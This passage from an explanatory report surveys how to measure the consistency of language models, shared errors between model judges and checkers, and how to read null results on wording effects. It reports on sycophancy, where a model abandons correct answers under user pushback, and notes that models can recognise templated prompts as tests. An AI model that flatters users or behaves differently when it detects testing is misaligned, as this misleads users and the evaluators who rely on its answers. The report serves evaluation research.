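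Consistency checks may be most useful for philosophical questions, where people often agree on how the answers should relate to each other even when they disagree on the answers. Caspar Oesterheld gives an example from decision theory, the study of rational choice. If a theory implies that one should take only one box in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, a model's confidence in taking one box should be at least as high as its confidence in the theory.

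In an experiment reported on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Oesterheld tested whether consistency indicates how well models reason about conceptual questions. Models scored written critiques from a dataset used to measure how often a model ranks the worse of two critiques above the better one. Oesterheld then had models reword 398 critiques, approved the new versions by hand, and collected 20 to 40 scores for each version.

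The inconsistency measure starts with the squared difference between the average scores of the two versions. Run-to-run variation alone makes the averages differ, so Oesterheld subtracts its contribution, (Var(X) + Var(Y))/n, where X and Y are the scores of the two versions and n is the number of scores for each. Dividing the result by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset keeps a model from looking consistent merely because it gives every critique nearly the same score.

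| What varied | Number of conditions | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking errors |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 32 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Nano's prompt and temperature | 116 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3's prompt and temperature | 105 | 0.03 |

The first figure leaves out one extremely inconsistent model, and including it lowers the correlation to 0.19. The second figure is more relevant to whether training for consistency would improve a model's judgment, because the model stays the same. A correlation of 0.24 means inconsistency accounts for only about 6% of the differences in ranking errors, although both measurements were noisy and the true relationship may be stronger. The result for Haiku 3 is compatible with no relationship. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was also among the most consistent. So far, consistency is therefore a weak sign of good philosophical judgment.

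### How often do two models make the same mistake?

People often ask a second model to check the first, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often one kind of shared error occurs, in which both models accept a false claim.

Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over many false claims are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only if both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of shared false acceptance. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is this average minus p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of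 √(p(1 − p)). Therefore:

shared false acceptance = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from related mistakes. If the error rates are 10% and 5%, the first term is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the square root is √(0.09 × 0.0475) = 0.065.

| Correlation ρ | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other model catches |
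|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

Two pairs of models with the same error rates can thus differ tenfold in how many errors they share. In the last row, the second model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so asking the second model adds nothing. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between two models' errors.

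### Counting shared mistakes without labels

The formula requires the error rates, which nobody can calculate without knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore extend the idea of Fluri and colleagues from one model to two. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask about each statement separately. A model that accepts both statements must have accepted a false one. If two models each accept both, they must have made the same mistake.

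In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of these ten, both models also accept the true statement. Someone who couldn't tell which statements were true could still count these six pairs and conclude that the rate of shared false acceptance is at least 6%. The true rate is 10%, but the other four shared errors don't show up as joint contradictions.

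No method can set a higher minimum from the answers alone without further assumptions. The maximum is usually of little use. If both models accept only the true statement in each of the remaining 90 pairs, an observer without labels can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that got all 90 wrong, and can say only that the rate lies between 6% and 100%.

This test misses most mistakes made by a model trained to answer consistently. Such a model has learned to accept one statement and reject the other, so when it makes a mistake, it usually gets the whole pair backwards. For example, it accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" when the reverse is correct, so its answers don't contradict each other. Two such models could make all ten mistakes together, and the minimum would be zero. This problem is growing because researchers can train models to be more coherent, as several experiments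 cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) show.

Gorbett and colleagues observed the effect in probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The probes had been trained on both statements of each pair. On three of the four datasets with such pairs, both probes got the whole pair backwards in 23% to 73% of their shared errors, compared with at most 5% for the models' own answers. Part of this difference arose because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything, which produces many contradictions. After a correction for this tendency, the method detected 30% to 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

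For opinions, the method can detect that two models are incoherent on the same items. It can't detect a shared bias, because models that consistently favour one side never accept both statements.

### How alike are the mistakes of real models?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

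Random picking is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Good models will also agree on a correct answer that a faulty answer key marks wrong. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and size. Even models from different companies may not give independent answers. On the first leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

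Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine model judges. The design effect formula used for repeated answers to one item makes nine such votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

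Choosing models from different families doesn't reliably solve the problem either. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the rate of shared false acceptance only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the shared false acceptance rate was slightly higher across families.

A single model's agreement with itself can be just as misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The participants ran each question 50 times, using either GPQA science questions or problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The rank correlation between the share of runs that gave the majority answer and whether that answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

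The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent on the science questions but no more accurate than the mid-sized one. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the questions, and 48% of these highly consistent answers were wrong. Since 52% of all its majority answers were wrong, high agreement was almost useless as a sign of correctness. Some of the consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same for only 56% of 48 sampled questions.

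Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of 14 questions, compared with about five expected by chance. The sample is small, and a few questions may have faulty answer keys, but the result fits the much larger study by Kim and colleagues.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, a study of school tutoring by Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), the questions are closer to opinion questions because answering them requires interpretation. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from mathematics lessons and said why the pupil had gone wrong. The options included a calculation slip, a gap in understanding, and too little information to tell. Without seeing the models' answers, two researchers labelled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements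 by discussion.

| Comparison | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|
| The three models with each other | 0.77 (alpha) |
| Each model with the final human labels | 0.52 to 0.60 (kappa) |
| The models' majority vote with the final human labels | 0.57 (kappa) |
| The two researchers before their discussion | 0.59 (kappa) |

The models agreed with each other partly because they shared a bias, which voting among them can't remove. When they misclassified another kind of difficulty, they most often labelled it a gap in understanding. They labelled 9% to 10% of the excerpts "too little information", compared with 21% for the humans. In one recording, a pupil's answer broke off mid-step, so nobody could know the result, but all three models labelled it a gap in understanding.

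The models all received the same prompt with 17 worked examples, which probably made their answers more alike. The human labels are also imperfect, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, so the study doesn't show that the humans were right whenever they differed from the models. But anyone who had seen only the alpha of 0.77 would have overestimated how well the models' diagnoses matched those of trained people.

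### When agreement does point to the truth

Other studies have found that agreement is a useful sign of correctness. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) compared repeated outputs on eight datasets for answering questions, summarising texts and writing database queries. Correct outputs were generally more similar to a model's other outputs than incorrect ones were.

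Agreement between different models can be more informative still. For *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. The model's own most frequent answer was right on 36.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different companies was right on 56.7%, the highest score possible with those solutions. There were only 30 AIME problems, but the panel also did better on 674 olympiad problems, with 72.6% against 65.4%. On the GPQA science questions, its 2.6-point advantage was not statistically significant.

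The difference between mathematics and science comes from the number of possible answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so two models that make unrelated mistakes will almost never arrive at the same wrong number. When a question has only a few options, wrong answers often coincide. The table shows the effect for two models that are each right 60% of the time and err independently.

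| Possible answers | When both models are wrong | Chance that an answer they agree on is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | They always agree | 69% |
| 4 | They agree a third of the time | 87% |
| 1,000 | They almost never agree | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | They fall for the same wrong answer half of the time | 82% |

Liu's results follow this pattern. The models on the panel never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. Ding's correlations between agreement and correctness were also higher for AIME than for GPQA in all six comparisons. The two studies therefore conflict less than you would expect from their titles.

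Agreement also stops being a good sign if the models are usually wrong. If the two models in the first row were each right only 40% of the time, an answer they agreed on would be right 31% of the time. And agreement can't separate good answers from bad ones if a model is equally consistent on both, as GPT-4.1 nearly was on the science questions.

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives one model's answer to a second model and measures how unlikely the answer is according to the second model. On general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this predicted mistakes better than measures of the first model's own uncertainty. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a disagreement between two models exposed a faulty translation that had passed as correct. It treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness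 and disagreement as strong evidence that the outputs need checking, but notes that two different outputs can both be acceptable.

For factual questions, researchers can test whether these conditions hold by trying the same models on similar questions with known answers. They can't do this for the euthanasia item, where nobody can measure how often the models are right or how closely their mistakes are related. The item also has only two main answers, so any mistaken answers can't spread across many alternatives. Models that disagree about it may simply weigh values differently. But their reasons often include checkable factual claims, such as claims about how often patients change their minds.

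## When does finding no effect of wording show that there is none?

Suppose a researcher rewords 40 opinion questions, and a model's answer changes from "no" to "yes" on five of them and never the other way. The share of "yes" answers has risen by 12.5 percentage points. But if the rewording had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and all five would go the same way about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). This p-value is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the effect is not statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the wording made no difference.

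### Why a high p-value is not enough

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no effect. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that it can therefore be evidence against that assumption but never for it. A high p-value may mean that wording has no effect, or that the study was too small to detect one. *Statistical significance and its critics* traces the standard warning, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", to Altman and Bland.

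*Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that a true effect is almost never exactly zero, so a larger sample would probably have made a nonsignificant result significant. The two spellings of R. A. Fisher's name, for example, had a tiny but real effect. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the effect of wording is too small to matter.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose a new wording turns 10% of a model's answers from "no" to "yes" and none from "yes" to "no". The test above needs at least six changed answers to reach significance. That happens only 21% of the time with 40 items, but 94% with 100. Changes in the opposite direction, including those due to run-to-run variation, make the effect harder to detect.

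Researchers can summarize a study's power with its minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect the study would detect 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 standard errors, and the standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. If a study's minimum detectable effect is 20 points, its null result is weak evidence against an effect of 10 points.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

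An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data rule this out. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST:

1. Choose an equivalence margin, the largest effect that is too small to matter.
2. Test whether the data rule out a positive effect larger than the margin.
3. Test whether they rule out a negative effect larger than the margin.
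4. Conclude that the two conditions are equivalent only if both tests are significant.

With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

Now suppose a model answers 200 items once under each of two wordings. Ten answers change from "no" to "yes" and eight from "yes" to "no". If b and c are these two counts and n is the number of items, then:

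net shift = (b − c) / n = 2/200 = 1 point

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √17.98 / 200 = 2.1 points

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, from about −2.5 to +4.5 points. The data therefore show that the wordings are equivalent within 5 points, but not within 3. The ordinary test for a difference gives p = 0.81, which does not measure how large an effect the data rule out.

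With a margin of 3 points, this study could hardly have succeeded. Even if nine answers had changed in each direction, the interval would have run from −3.5 to +3.5. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average, but they still make it less certain. For an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true shift is zero, a study needs about

n = 8.56 × f / m²

items, where f is the flip rate and m is the margin, both as fractions.

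| Flip rate | Margin of 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 1,100 | 4,300 |
| 9% | 310 | 860 | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,900 | 4,300 | 17,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items a study needs. The study needs even more items if the true shift is not quite zero, but fewer if the researcher averages several runs of each prompt.

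*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula for comparing a model with a compressed version of it, but uses 6.18 in place of 8.56. When the true difference is zero, this gives only 60% power instead of the stated 80%, because either of the two tests can fail and 6.18 allows for a failure of only one. Singh's sample sizes should therefore be almost 40% larger.

An effect can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin, and it can also be neither significant nor demonstrably small. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that all four combinations of significance and equivalence results are possible. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found a case of both significance and equivalence. They gave 15 models logic puzzles in English and Korean. On directly translated types of puzzle, accuracy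 differed between the languages by −2.7 to +5.0 points across the 12 models they compared, which was equivalent within the 10-point margin they had set in advance. For four models, ordinary tests on a subset of the puzzles still found significant differences of up to 4.8 points, though without a correction for testing many models.

Singh found that most of 1,398 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, taken from a public leaderboard, were inconclusive. The two models were shown to be equivalent within 2 points in 5% of comparisons and significantly different in 27%. In 69%, the test had too few items to show either.

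### How large may the margin be?

The margin should depend on what people will use the result for. In medicine, patients can help set it. On a 100-millimetre pain scale described in *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with back pain start to report feeling "slightly better" rather than "equal" after a change of 9 millimetres.

No such threshold exists for a model's opinions, but researchers can often derive one from the conclusion they plan to draw. Suppose a researcher wants to report that model A supports 62% of a list of policies and model B supports 55%. If rewording could lower A's figure by 3.5 points and raise B's by the same amount, the gap might come from the wording alone. The margin for each model should therefore be well below 3.5 points.

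Choi and colleagues chose a margin of 10 points because their benchmark defines its difficulty levels by accuracy bands of plus or minus 10 points. This suits their purpose, and they say that equivalence within the margin does not mean equal accuracy. The margin would be too wide for many opinion surveys, because a rise in support from 45% to 54% would count as no change.

Researchers should set the margin before they see the results, because any data will pass the test if the margin is wide enough. In the example with 200 items, a researcher who saw the interval first could choose a margin of 4.6 points and claim equivalence.

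Zhang and Yang (2026) handle this problem well in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. They had older and newer versions of three models score research proposals, and tested whether giving both versions the same facts about a proposal would bring their scores closer. The gap narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more. Because they calculated 0.143 from the data, they call it an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence. Readers can then decide whether a smaller effect would matter. For another result the bound was 0.427, which they consider too wide to support a null, so they call that result inconclusive.

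Exclusion bounds are also useful when an author hasn't set a margin, which is common. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor can provide evidence for the absence of an effect. *Replication of null results* defines it as

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | an effect)

A Bayes factor above 1 favors no effect, one below 1 favors an effect, and one close to 1 barely favors either. Multiplying the odds someone gave to "no effect" before the study by the Bayes factor gives the odds they should accept afterwards.

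The denominator is the difficult part. As *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* explains, researchers can't predict the data from "an effect" until they specify how large it might be, usually as a distribution of possible sizes. The table shows the results for the 200 items, assuming that possible effect sizes follow a bell curve centered on zero.

| Standard deviation of the possible effects | Bayes factor for no effect |
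|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.3 |
| 5 points | 2.3 |
| 20 points | 8.5 |

By a common convention, used in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is anecdotal evidence, one between 3 and 10 is some evidence, and one above 10 is strong evidence. The same 18 changed answers are therefore some evidence against the large effects in the last row, but almost none against the small effects in the first. Someone who started out thinking that no effect and the distribution in the middle row were equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at 70%. A Bayes factor is hard to interpret if the researcher doesn't report the alternative hypothesis.

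According to Halsey, equivalence tests and confidence intervals help us judge whether an effect is too small to matter, while Bayes factors help us judge whether there is any effect at all. For most questions about wording, the equivalence test is more useful, because a tiny effect is harmless.

### A confirmed null and an unresolved one

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, obtained two nonsignificant results and interpreted them differently. They studied sycophancy by having a simulated user object to a model's answer and counting how often the model gave in. In one experiment, they moved an instruction to answer concisely from the user's objection to the original question without changing its wording. In a multiple-choice version, they moved an instruction to reply only with a letter, which was phrased slightly differently in the two places. The table gives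 the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

| | Free-form answers | Multiple choice (compressed model) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 196 | 36 |
| Change in how often the model gave in | +0.7 points | −7.8 points |
| p-value for a difference | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Margin | 4.5 points | 15.2 points |
| Verdict | Confirmed null | Unresolved |

A researcher who took a p-value above 0.05 to mean "no effect" would have reported no effect in both cases. That conclusion is well supported for the free-form answers. The equivalence test was significant (p = 0.04) with a margin that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance, and the Bayes factor in favor of no effect was 11.9.

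The multiple-choice result could be a chance fluctuation or a substantial effect. Gupta and colleagues explain that its margin is wider because there were fewer items. But the size of an effect that matters doesn't depend on the number of items, and under a margin of 15.2 points, a fall from 50% to 35% would count as no change. They were right not to call the result a null. When they repeated the experiment with the uncompressed model, the rate fell by 11.1 points, with a p-value of 0.0455. The paper also gives a second p-value of 0.017 for the original fall of 7.8 points, so it is unclear whether the first result was nonsignificant.

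Gupta and colleagues also warn against comparing models by whether each one's effect is significant. If rewording shifts one model's answers by 6 points with p = 0.04 and another's by 5 points with p = 0.07, the two models are probably about equally sensitive to wording. A researcher who wants to claim that one is more sensitive has to test the difference between the two effects, preferably on the same items.

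### When the average stays the same but the answers change

In the example with 200 items, the model's average support is equivalent across wordings to within 5 points, yet 18 answers (9%) changed. Some of those changes may be run-to-run variation. The null result applies only to the average, so it is useful to a researcher who wants to describe the model's overall leaning, but not to a user who asks about one of the 18 items and gets the opposite answer. Hua and colleagues' finding that prompt templates hardly affect average accuracy has the same limitation.

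Singh shows how often equal scores hide changes in individual answers. Among 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy for both, but in 128 of these the two models were right on different items. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. The ordinary test correctly gives a p-value of 1 here, because the changes balance exactly. Across all comparisons, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy.

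An average can also hide a systematic effect if it goes in opposite directions on different items. Zhang and Yang found that Gemma 4 scored proposals 0.11 standard deviations more strictly than Gemma 3 on average, with an interval that included zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. A rewording could similarly raise a model's support for left-wing policies and lower it for right-wing ones without changing the average.

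Gupta and colleagues' confirmed null may also hide opposite changes. Qwen3-4B gave in 0.7 points more often overall, but it abandoned correct answers less often (28.8% of the time, down from 32.8%), so it must have accepted the user's corrections more often when it had been wrong. The 4-point fall may be due to chance, but the equivalence test on the overall rate doesn't address it.

A researcher who wants to claim that individual answers stay the same has to test the flip rate. Finding no flips in 30 independent items is still compatible with a true flip rate of up to 9.5%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is 0.905³⁰, or 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% by the same standard takes 299 independent items without a flip. Thirty paraphrases of the euthanasia question would not count as 30 independent items.

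### Floors and ceilings

A wording effect can be very hard to detect if a model already gives nearly the same answer every time. The table shows how much the answers change if a rewording raises the log-odds of "yes" by 1, and roughly how many runs of each wording an ordinary test needs to detect that change 80% of the time.

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Change | Runs per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
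| 50% | 73% | 23 points | 65 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | 140 |
| 97.3% | 99% | 1.7 points | 1,000 |

The rewording has the same effect on the model's scores in every row. In the last row, the answers are already close to the highest possible value (a ceiling), so they have little room to rise. Similarly, a model that almost never answers "yes" is near a floor, so a rewording that makes "yes" less likely will hardly change its answers.

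An equivalence test doesn't solve this problem. Few answers change near a floor or ceiling, so the confidence interval is narrow and the test passes easily. The researcher can correctly conclude that the rewording hardly changes the answers to these items, but the same rewording might change many answers to items on which the model is less certain. A list of opinion questions that the model nearly always answers "yes" would be a poor test of whether wording matters.

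Choi and colleagues avoided a misleading null of this kind by leaving out three models that solved less than 3% of all their tasks. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 2.3% of the translated puzzles in English and 1.2% in Korean. It would have passed any reasonable equivalence test because it could solve almost none in either language. Gupta and colleagues had a similar concern about Qwen3-4B, which gave in on only 4.7% of multiple-choice trials without format instructions. Their confirmed null comes from free-form answers, where the rate was 35.6% and could have moved in either direction.

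A coarse answer format can hide an effect too. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer in every usable trial, so its answers could not show whether it had been altered. But its stated confidence tended to be lower after an alteration. If one altered and one unaltered run were picked at random, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the altered run 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a study of wording, token probabilities, a rating scale or many repeated runs might reveal a shift that single yes-or-no answers miss.

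Ferrara also checked that the method would detect a model that could report such changes. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report them got all 200 test trials right. A researcher who finds no effect of paraphrasing can run a similar check, such as rewording each question to reverse its meaning. If the answers still don't change, the lack of effect from paraphrasing is probably due to the model or the scoring.

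### How far does a null result reach?

A null result applies to the kinds of wordings and items tested and to the model version that answered them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) are careful about this limit in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They study "Protection Mode", in which a model attends first to a person or animal in little danger and leaves an object to be damaged. In one item, rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolor, and the model must say which it would move under cover first.

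Li and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the wording by having Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of their 285 prompts once. Two other models checked the rewrites, and the researchers ran the 262 that both accepted on four models, four times each. The table shows how often the models chose the person or animal.

| Model | Original | Rewrite | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
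| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, as do those for a second measure, the share of prompts on which the model chose the person or animal at least once. But with a margin of 10 points, only the first three models would pass an equivalence test. Jev's result is compatible with a fall of 22 points, so it is hardly evidence of robustness. The intervals are wide for 262 prompts because the prompts are variations on only 34 basic scenes, which Li and colleagues rightly treated as the independent units.

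The comparison is also weaker because the labelers changed. Li and colleagues reused their earlier answers to the original prompts, which a panel of models had labeled, but a single different model labeled most of the answers to the rewrites. If the panel and the single model labeled differently, that could have created or hidden a small shift. This doesn't affect Jev, whose structured answers needed no labeling.

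Li and colleagues conclude only that their results are robust to the rewrites they tested, and say that other rewordings might have an effect. They instructed Gemini to keep the two possible actions in their original order when rewriting, so their null result doesn't cover changes in option order, which often have a much larger effect than paraphrasing.

Testing more wordings lets a researcher generalize a null result further, but only slowly. If ten paraphrases are drawn at random from all the acceptable ones and none has a meaningful effect, up to 26% of acceptable paraphrases could still have one, by the same calculation as for flips. Real samples are usually less informative, because a single model writes all the paraphrases in a similar style.

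A null result may also not hold after a small change elsewhere in the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' free-form experiment, the user's objection didn't say what the right answer was. When they added a specific answer to the objection, moving the instruction lowered the rate at which Qwen3-4B gave in by 4.8 points. This drop was not significant (p = 0.26), but it exceeded the 4.5-point margin of the confirmed null.

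A finding of no effect in one model version also may not hold for the next. Zhang and Yang paraphrased the instructions for two versions of Mistral Small, which scored 48 proposals. For version 3.1, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.94 with the original wording and 0.87 with the paraphrase, which they describe as essentially unchanged. For version 3.2, the same paraphrase raised the standard deviation from 0.31 to 0.53, and the share of proposals given the most common score fell from 90% to 65%. Even for version 3.1, the finding of no effect depends on the measure, because that share rose from 42% to 60%.

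### A checklist for reading a null result

1. **What was the estimate, and how wide is its interval?** If the paper gives only a p-value, the reader can't tell a small effect from a small study. If it gives the number of flips in each direction, the formula above produces the interval.
2. **Did the researchers set a margin in advance, and is it small enough for the conclusion they draw?** If they calculated it from the data, it is an exclusion bound.
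3. **Could the study have detected an effect that matters?** Look for the minimum detectable effect, or for a deliberate change that the method did detect.
4. **What alternative did the researchers use for a Bayes factor?** A large value may rule out only large effects.
5. **How many individual answers changed?** Compare the flip rate with the noise floor, and check whether subgroups of items moved in opposite directions.
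6. **Were the answers near a floor or ceiling?** An item that gets "yes" 99% of the time is a weak test of wording.
7. **How many independent items and wordings were there?** Thousands of runs can come from a few dozen scenes or a single paraphrase.
8. **What was the comparison?** No more change than under a paraphrase is a different result from no more change than under a repeated prompt.
9. **Which kinds of rewording and which model version did the study cover?** A null for paraphrases doesn't extend to the order of the options, and a new version of the model needs a new test.

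## If answers stay the same, what does that show about the model?

Suppose a model keeps answering "yes" to the euthanasia question across many runs and wordings. A lasting disposition to favour euthanasia would explain this, but so would several other causes. Each of these explanations predicts a different result in some further test.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
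| A lasting disposition | Raise the issue in a very different setting, such as a request for advice from a patient's family | The same leaning appears |
| A trained neutral script or refusal (for a stable "neither") | Ask about something on which almost nobody is neutral, or ask for reasons first | "Neither" appears where it makes no sense, or disappears when the format changes |
| A habit of agreeing, or of picking one position | State the opposite view, or swap the options | The model accepts both views, or picks the same position again |
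| A cue that all the wordings share | Remove the cue, for example by no longer forcing a choice | The answer changes |

### Habits, scripts and shared cues

Perfectly stable answers can come from a habit unrelated to the question. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models chose among four meaningless labels, such as "ZK" and "RV", which appeared in changing orders. Grok 3 picked the first label in all 50 runs, but that label was RV in only 11 of them. If RV had always come first, Grok 3 would have seemed to have a completely stable preference for it.

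Political answers can follow a habit too. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models vote on 48 proposals from Swiss referendums. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of them and Mistral Large on 40. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where "yes" was the progressive answer and 94% of those where "yes" was the conservative answer, so a researcher who had tested only progressive proposals would have called it conservative. Barmettler interprets the pattern as aversion to change. However, "no" always meant rejecting a change, so a preference for the word itself would look the same. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German but 38% in Italian, which a general aversion to change can't explain.

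Reversing a statement is a good test for such habits. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) took 239 policy statements from voter questionnaires in seven European countries and wrote paraphrases, negations and opposites of each. They also gave 50 of the statements, with their variants, to six students. Judged on paraphrases alone, Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as the students, with a kappa of 0.89 against their 0.90. Negations showed a difference. Answers should reverse when a statement is negated, so kappa should be strongly negative, and it was −0.69 for the students but only −0.36 for the model.

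A model can also give stable answers because it was trained to follow a neutral script. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, asked ten models about 20 subjective topics and scored the answers from −1 to 1, with 0 for neutral. Some of the models' apparent moderation depended on the prompt format. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reason before answering, the average strength of its opinions rose from 0.45 to 0.64. For Llama 3.3 70B it fell from 0.79 to 0.69, so reasoning doesn't simply bring out hidden opinions.

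Refusals can be equally dependent on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of Barmettler's proposals when given a short German summary, but only 13% when given the full official text. Repeating only the short version would have suggested that the model had a firm policy of staying out of politics.

A cue is harder to spot when every prompt contains it. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a study that asked models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever saves several people but kills one. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked for "Yes or No". The replication sent this prompt 1,000 times to each of four models, then tried other versions, including one that described the scenario instead of naming it and one that asked for "No or Yes". It found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points, which repeating the original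 prompt could not have revealed, however similar the answers were.

Many studies also build a cue into a whole set of prompts by inserting a phrase such as "climate change is severe" into dozens of templates like "Write an essay about X". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such prompts with more natural ones that a language model had written from real examples. The templates exaggerated the models' leaning in the direction of the inserted phrase, most clearly when the prompt was supposed to be neutral. A model's answers to fifty templates with the same phrase can therefore be consistent and still misrepresent its leaning.

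A model may also recognise a templated prompt as a test. Chalkidis had people and language models rank prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. People ranked the templated prompt first in 25% of cases, and models did so in 16%. This suggests that models can recognise such prompts, but Chalkidis did not test whether recognising them changes the models' answers.

Memorization is another possible cause of stable answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of Barmettler's proposals. This may reflect recall of the actual referendum results rather than firm political judgment, since its German votes matched those results 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in such matches for votes held after a model's release, but the paper gives figures for only two models, Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, with eight later votes each. Invented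 proposals would be a better test of whether memorization explains the stability.

### The same answer for the same meaning, a different answer for a different meaning

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose a criterion that a mere habit can't meet. A model should give the same distribution of answers to prompts with the same intent, meaning what the user wants to know, and different distributions to prompts with different intents. They divide the variance of the answers, v, into three shares that add up to 1:

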